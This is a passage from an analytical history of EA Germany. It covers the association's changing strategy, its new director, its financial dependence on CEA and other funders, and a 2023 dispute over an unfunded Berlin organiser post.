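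This almost reversed the earlier plans. In its review of 2020, the board had put local groups first and argued for a wider audience than future leaders. The 2023 strategy still treated local organisers as the best way to grow. By 2025 the association was handing most of its work with local organisers to CEA and looking for gifted students itself. There is a good argument for the change, since a small staff had spent two years on calls and retreats that fewer and fewer people attended. The risk, which readers had raised in 2023, is that staff would misjudge who is promising. The new rule for conversations bases admission on steps people have already taken, which at least involves less guesswork than estimating their potential.

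Tegeler did not know how well the association's measures predicted later outcomes, and wanted to track pledges, career changes and involvement over time. After a year of weekly job recommendations to 320 people, she had too little feedback to say whether the recommendations had helped. She also questioned the employer-of-record service, because the team had never worked out in detail what grantees could use instead. No outside evaluator appears to have checked the association's results. EA Netherlands, the Dutch national group, reported in March 2026 that it had commissioned the first independent evaluation of a national EA organisation's impact.

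### A new director in Berlin

In 2026 Niels Doehring took over the association's strategy and direction from Tegeler. The handover seems to have come in or after the spring, since Tegeler was still publishing the announcement for EAGxBerlin 2026 in March, together with Ranke and Canzler, who has worked for the association since 2023. Doehring had worked as a neuroscientist and organised EAGxBerlin 2025, and he had recently moved to Berlin.

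Doehring presented his priorities at an evening event in Berlin. According to the invitation, part of his new focus would be more in-person events in the city, and he wanted to hear what people expected from the association. People in Berlin can meet every week, which Tegeler missed in national work, but local events do less for members in Munich or Aachen. No annual report on 2025 or written strategy for 2026 appears to be public, so it is not yet clear how much of Tegeler's plan Doehring will keep.

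## How did reliance on one funder shape the work?

CEA never refused Allgaier funding, so he never lost a post for lack of money, but it did refuse the association a grant in January 2020.

In early 2021 the association wanted to raise money for an employee of its own. It put the renewal of Allgaier's grant first because his position would otherwise fall vacant, which would have left Germany with no paid organiser. The choice was generous, since the association had no control over his work, but also practical, since two German applications to the same funder might have competed with each other. CEA renewed the grant, and the association did not hire anyone until late that year.

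### Should community builders have more than one funder?

While Allgaier was running EA Berlin, EA Forum user JanB argued that CEA's grants seemed to be the only source of funding for local organisers worldwide. The EA Meta Fund, another pool of donations, had paid some of them in earlier rounds but now referred them to CEA. An AI safety researcher turned down by one funder could try several others or look for a job at a university or company, but a community builder had few such options.

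JanB wanted at least a few grantmakers with different views and contacts, preferably at different organisations. Until then, private donors needed to give less weight to a rejection by CEA than to rejections by several funders, which would normally be a good reason to hesitate, because the organiser had failed to convince only one funder.

JanB had written that a single person at CEA made all these decisions. Harri Besceli, who led the grants programme, corrected this, explaining that in the latest round he had done most of the interviews and written the recommendations, which two people at CEA and then two outside advisers reviewed. The executive director was consulted before the recommendations became final. Besceli guessed that he had put in 70% of the time spent on decisions since the programme began, other CEA staff 25% and outsiders 5%. JanB changed the headline, but at least one reader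 had already repeated the claim elsewhere.

Besceli also defended keeping most of the work in one place. The programme made about 30 grants a year, worth roughly $1 million, with about one full-time employee. Good decisions required knowledge of the community, how groups do good and grantmaking, and he thought it was hard to acquire all of this without specialising. The applications were fairly similar, so experience with one helped with the next. A specialist could get much of the benefit of other viewpoints by asking for advice. He thought more capacity would be better spent on supporting organisers than on choosing them, although he was not very confident about any of this.

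He also worried that more funders would mean more harmful projects. Another commenter had raised the same problem, calling it the unilateralist's curse. If a project needs only one approval to go ahead, the most optimistic funder decides. If each funder independently has a 10% chance of approving a bad project by mistake, the chance that at least one of five approves it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

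The same arithmetic supports JanB's view. If each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, the project goes unfunded 30% of the time with one funder, but only about 0.2% of the time with five. These numbers are invented, and real funders talk to each other, which weakens both effects. Whether more funders are better depends on how harmful the bad projects are and how many good ones go unfunded. A bad organiser can put newcomers off EA for good, so Besceli's concern was reasonable, but it applies less to a renewal, where the funder has already seen the person's work.

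Some readers thought JanB had exaggerated the problem. One argued by analogy that it would be alarming if a single foundation paid for all malaria work, but much less so if it paid for one particular vaccine. Local groups are likewise only one way of building the movement, alongside conferences, books and media work, which had other funders. A Harvard organiser added that student groups there could get money from the university and from alumni. German groups without rich alumni would have found this harder.

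When somebody mentioned that the Czech national group had found private donors before CEA's programme existed, Allgaier asked how. He had assumed that a group needed several years of evidence and some former students earning salaries before private donors would support it, as he believed had happened in Norway. A commenter who had helped set up CEA suggested treating a national group like any other new charity, since some funders look for very young organisations and like to feel that their money makes a difference. The funders and advice services they listed were British, but the same approach could have worked in Germany.

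Besceli's reply answered well the fear that one person's preferences decided everything. It was less reassuring to organisers who worried that CEA might change its plans or run short of money, because outside advisers could do nothing about either.

### More funders, much of the same money

CEA then narrowed the programme. Besceli told organisers that CEA might accept new applications from only some groups and was discussing this with the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants for building the movement. From May 2021 CEA focused on certain universities, cities and countries, and the Infrastructure Fund began to consider groups elsewhere. In 2022 Open Philanthropy took over most of the funding for university groups.

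Organisers could now ask someone other than CEA for funding, which was part of what JanB had asked for. But most of the money still came from Open Philanthropy, which provided about 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's income in 2022 and had provided most of CEA's until 2021. One of its teams had directed about 55% of the roughly $290 million in known funding for EA movement building between 2012 and mid-2023. Probably fewer than ten EA groups in the world had ever received money from private donors.

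Different staff can disagree about an application, so the extra funders protected organisers against one person's misjudgement. They gave much less protection against a general shortage like the one in late 2022, when money became scarce for all the funders.

### The dispute over a paid post in Berlin

Allgaier gave up paid community building in 2022, and volunteers ran the Berlin group. The association, by then called EA Germany, held a hiring round for a community manager there. CEA decided not to fund the post, and the association cancelled it after identifying the top candidates.

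In 2023 Allgaier wrote on the EA Forum that CEA had withdrawn money it had committed. He had been told that this was mainly because CEA had made city groups a lower priority after cases of sexual harassment in the movement became public that February, though he added that there might be other reasons he did not know about. He could understand why funders were hesitant, but as far as he knew, none of the cases had happened in Germany, and people at CEA and elsewhere had described the German community as particularly friendly and healthy.

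Jesse Rothman of CEA replied that CEA had not retracted any funding, because it had never guaranteed any. When EA Germany approached CEA in the autumn of 2022, CEA welcomed a hiring round but warned that the bar for another full-time post in Germany would be quite high. In November, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Its charitable fund had provided around 30% of known funding for movement building that year. CEA then told EA Germany that it could continue hiring but that funding had become less likely.

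According to Rothman, CEA looked at how much it was already spending on groups in Germany and concluded that the same money might do more good in a new country or region. He said the harassment cases had played no part. He regretted any misunderstanding and praised the Berlin group's size and achievements.

Both men accepted that money was tighter, that the Berlin group was strong and that CEA had not paid for an organiser there. They also agreed that groups could benefit from more funders. They disagreed about whether CEA had made a commitment and about why it said no.

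Rothman is the better source on the reason for the decision, because he was speaking for the organisation that made it, while Allgaier was no longer on a grant and was passing on what somebody had told him. Rothman's explanation also fits the timing, since the shortage began months before the cases became public. Still, somebody at CEA or in Germany may have given Allgaier the other reason in good faith, and Rothman would naturally prefer an explanation that did not link a healthy group to a scandal elsewhere.

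The evidence about a commitment is more mixed. In their strategy for 2023, Tegeler and Gruban reported that funding for two further roles "was promised but is not finalised as of December 2022". They did not name the roles or the funder. If one was the Berlin post, people at the association had taken CEA's encouragement as close to a promise, though they knew it was not final. That would explain why Allgaier spoke of committed money and how Rothman could deny it. It would also explain the candidates' surprise, though the association may simply not have passed on CEA's warnings.

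Even if Rothman's account is entirely correct, dependence on CEA meant that Berlin could be refused a paid organiser who was worth the money, because CEA had to consider whether the money would do more good in another country. A German donor who cared about Berlin would have asked only whether the post was worthwhile. CEA's decision may well have been right for the movement, because a first organiser in a new country can plausibly achieve more than an extra one in Germany. But neither the Berlin group nor the association could do much about it. Allgaier thought it fair to spend less on general EA groups when total funding fell, and saw strong arguments for groups devoted to particular causes or careers. He still found it wrong that such a large city group could not get even a part-time organiser.

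### What Allgaier concluded

The decision did not affect Allgaier's own income, but it led him to write that relying entirely on CEA was riskier than he had thought. He added that city and national groups should probably give more priority to finding other funders.

Allgaier later wrote that he was very grateful to CEA and its donors, but that as director he had sometimes found it hard to know that his organisation depended financially on one foundation, whose constraints might differ from its own. He thought Rob Gledhill, who managed CEA's community building grants, had handled this dilemma very well, but that even an excellent grantmaker could not replace a variety of funders.

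Allgaier gave no example of CEA forcing him to drop or start a project, and its approval of all his applications suggests that they mostly agreed. But this is weak evidence that he was free to do as he liked, because someone who needs a renewal may leave out the plans least likely to appeal to the funder, and nobody else would know about them.

Allgaier thought shared spaces might manage without grants, because members could pay most of the costs. A co-working office for effective altruists in Berlin was doing well, and a second related space called Aurea had just opened. It is easier to charge members for desks they use themselves than for the salary of someone who coaches newcomers.

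Allgaier also wanted German organisers to be able to decide whom to admit to their events. He knew of at least one person whom an American organiser had rejected but whom he thought the average German organiser would have accepted, and he suspected there were more. When CEA leaned towards rejecting a borderline applicant and German organisers did not, he thought it might be best for the Germans to make their own decision, while still working with CEA wherever they could.

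Allgaier thought organisers could invite whomever they liked to a private party, but that a large community event needed some accountability. It bothered him that organisers often decided in confidence, so the person affected could not give their side and might never learn the reason. There is a case for confidentiality when somebody has complained about an applicant and fears being identified. Local organisers may also be too close to the people involved. Allgaier's rule that at least one other organiser should review a rejection deals with personal dislike better than with either of these problems.

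Funding makes such independence harder. CEA's events team has the final say on admissions to its own EA Global conferences. Allgaier told a disappointed applicant this and suggested trying an EAGx because the bar was lower. But CEA also funds EAGx conferences, so a German team that admitted someone against CEA's advice would be disagreeing with the organisation whose funding it needed for next year's event.

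He was more cautious about using the EA name. He encouraged people to start projects without waiting for permission, but thought anyone planning to use the name publicly should at least tell CEA or a full-time local community builder and ask what to consider. Newcomers in particular might overlook ways a project could harm other EA organisations. They could still go ahead without the name, or first try the idea on a small scale with people who would give honest feedback. He also warned against overestimating the danger. As with admissions, he wanted organisers to consult CEA without always needing its approval.

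### Did the association become less dependent?

After Allgaier left, the association's revenue grew roughly a thousandfold in about a year, from almost nothing. The money let it hire staff, but it also now had much more to lose. CEA cut its grant by 40% from 2023 to 2024. The association reduced its costs and asked for donations. It had already received €59,000 when it published its appeal, and individual donors later covered the remaining €37,000.

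The two sums come to €96,000, more than a quarter of the roughly €360,000 that the association expected to spend on its core activities in 2024, which exclude EAGxBerlin and the grants it administered for others. Allgaier's doubts about private funding had been reasonable for a young group, but finding these donors after only two years with paid staff was a considerable success.

Donations did not give EA Germany a reserve, however. In late 2024 it was waiting for CEA's February decision on its 2025 funding. Full renewal would leave no gap, but a reduction could leave it up to €74,000 short, about a fifth of its core spending the year before. If CEA renewed nothing, EA Germany had no money set aside to keep going from March. Its staff therefore had to plan the year, including a new programme for gifted students, before they knew whether they could pay for it.

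The association's other large grant came from Open Philanthropy's global health and wellbeing programme, through Effektiv Spenden. A different team at Open Philanthropy had supported CEA, so this one might decide differently, but both belonged to the same organisation. Part of the grant was meant to pay for a communications manager from February 2025. That part could not easily replace a general grant if CEA withdrew, because it would not pay for staff to run the programmes.

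The association also earned income from its administrative services, keeping 6% of the grants it handled to cover its own costs. To fill a €74,000 gap with these fees, it would have had to handle more than €1.2 million in additional grants, even if doing so had cost nothing.

CEA's decision was due in February 2025 but does not appear to be public. Tegeler published her strategy two months later without mentioning the outcome, although she named a broad range of funding sources as part of the resilient community she wanted. She planned a retreat for about 70 people and the next EAGxBerlin, so a complete loss of funding is unlikely, but a smaller cut is possible. Handing the introductory course and most support for local groups to CEA would have saved staff time, but she gave other reasons, such as falling attendance, and there is no evidence that CEA made it a condition of funding.

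The association survived anyway. In *Meet EA Germany's new director Niels Doehring*, Doehring and Milli announced plans for Berlin. If these go ahead, the city will get some of the paid work that CEA declined to fund in 2023, from a director who is also responsible for the rest of Germany.
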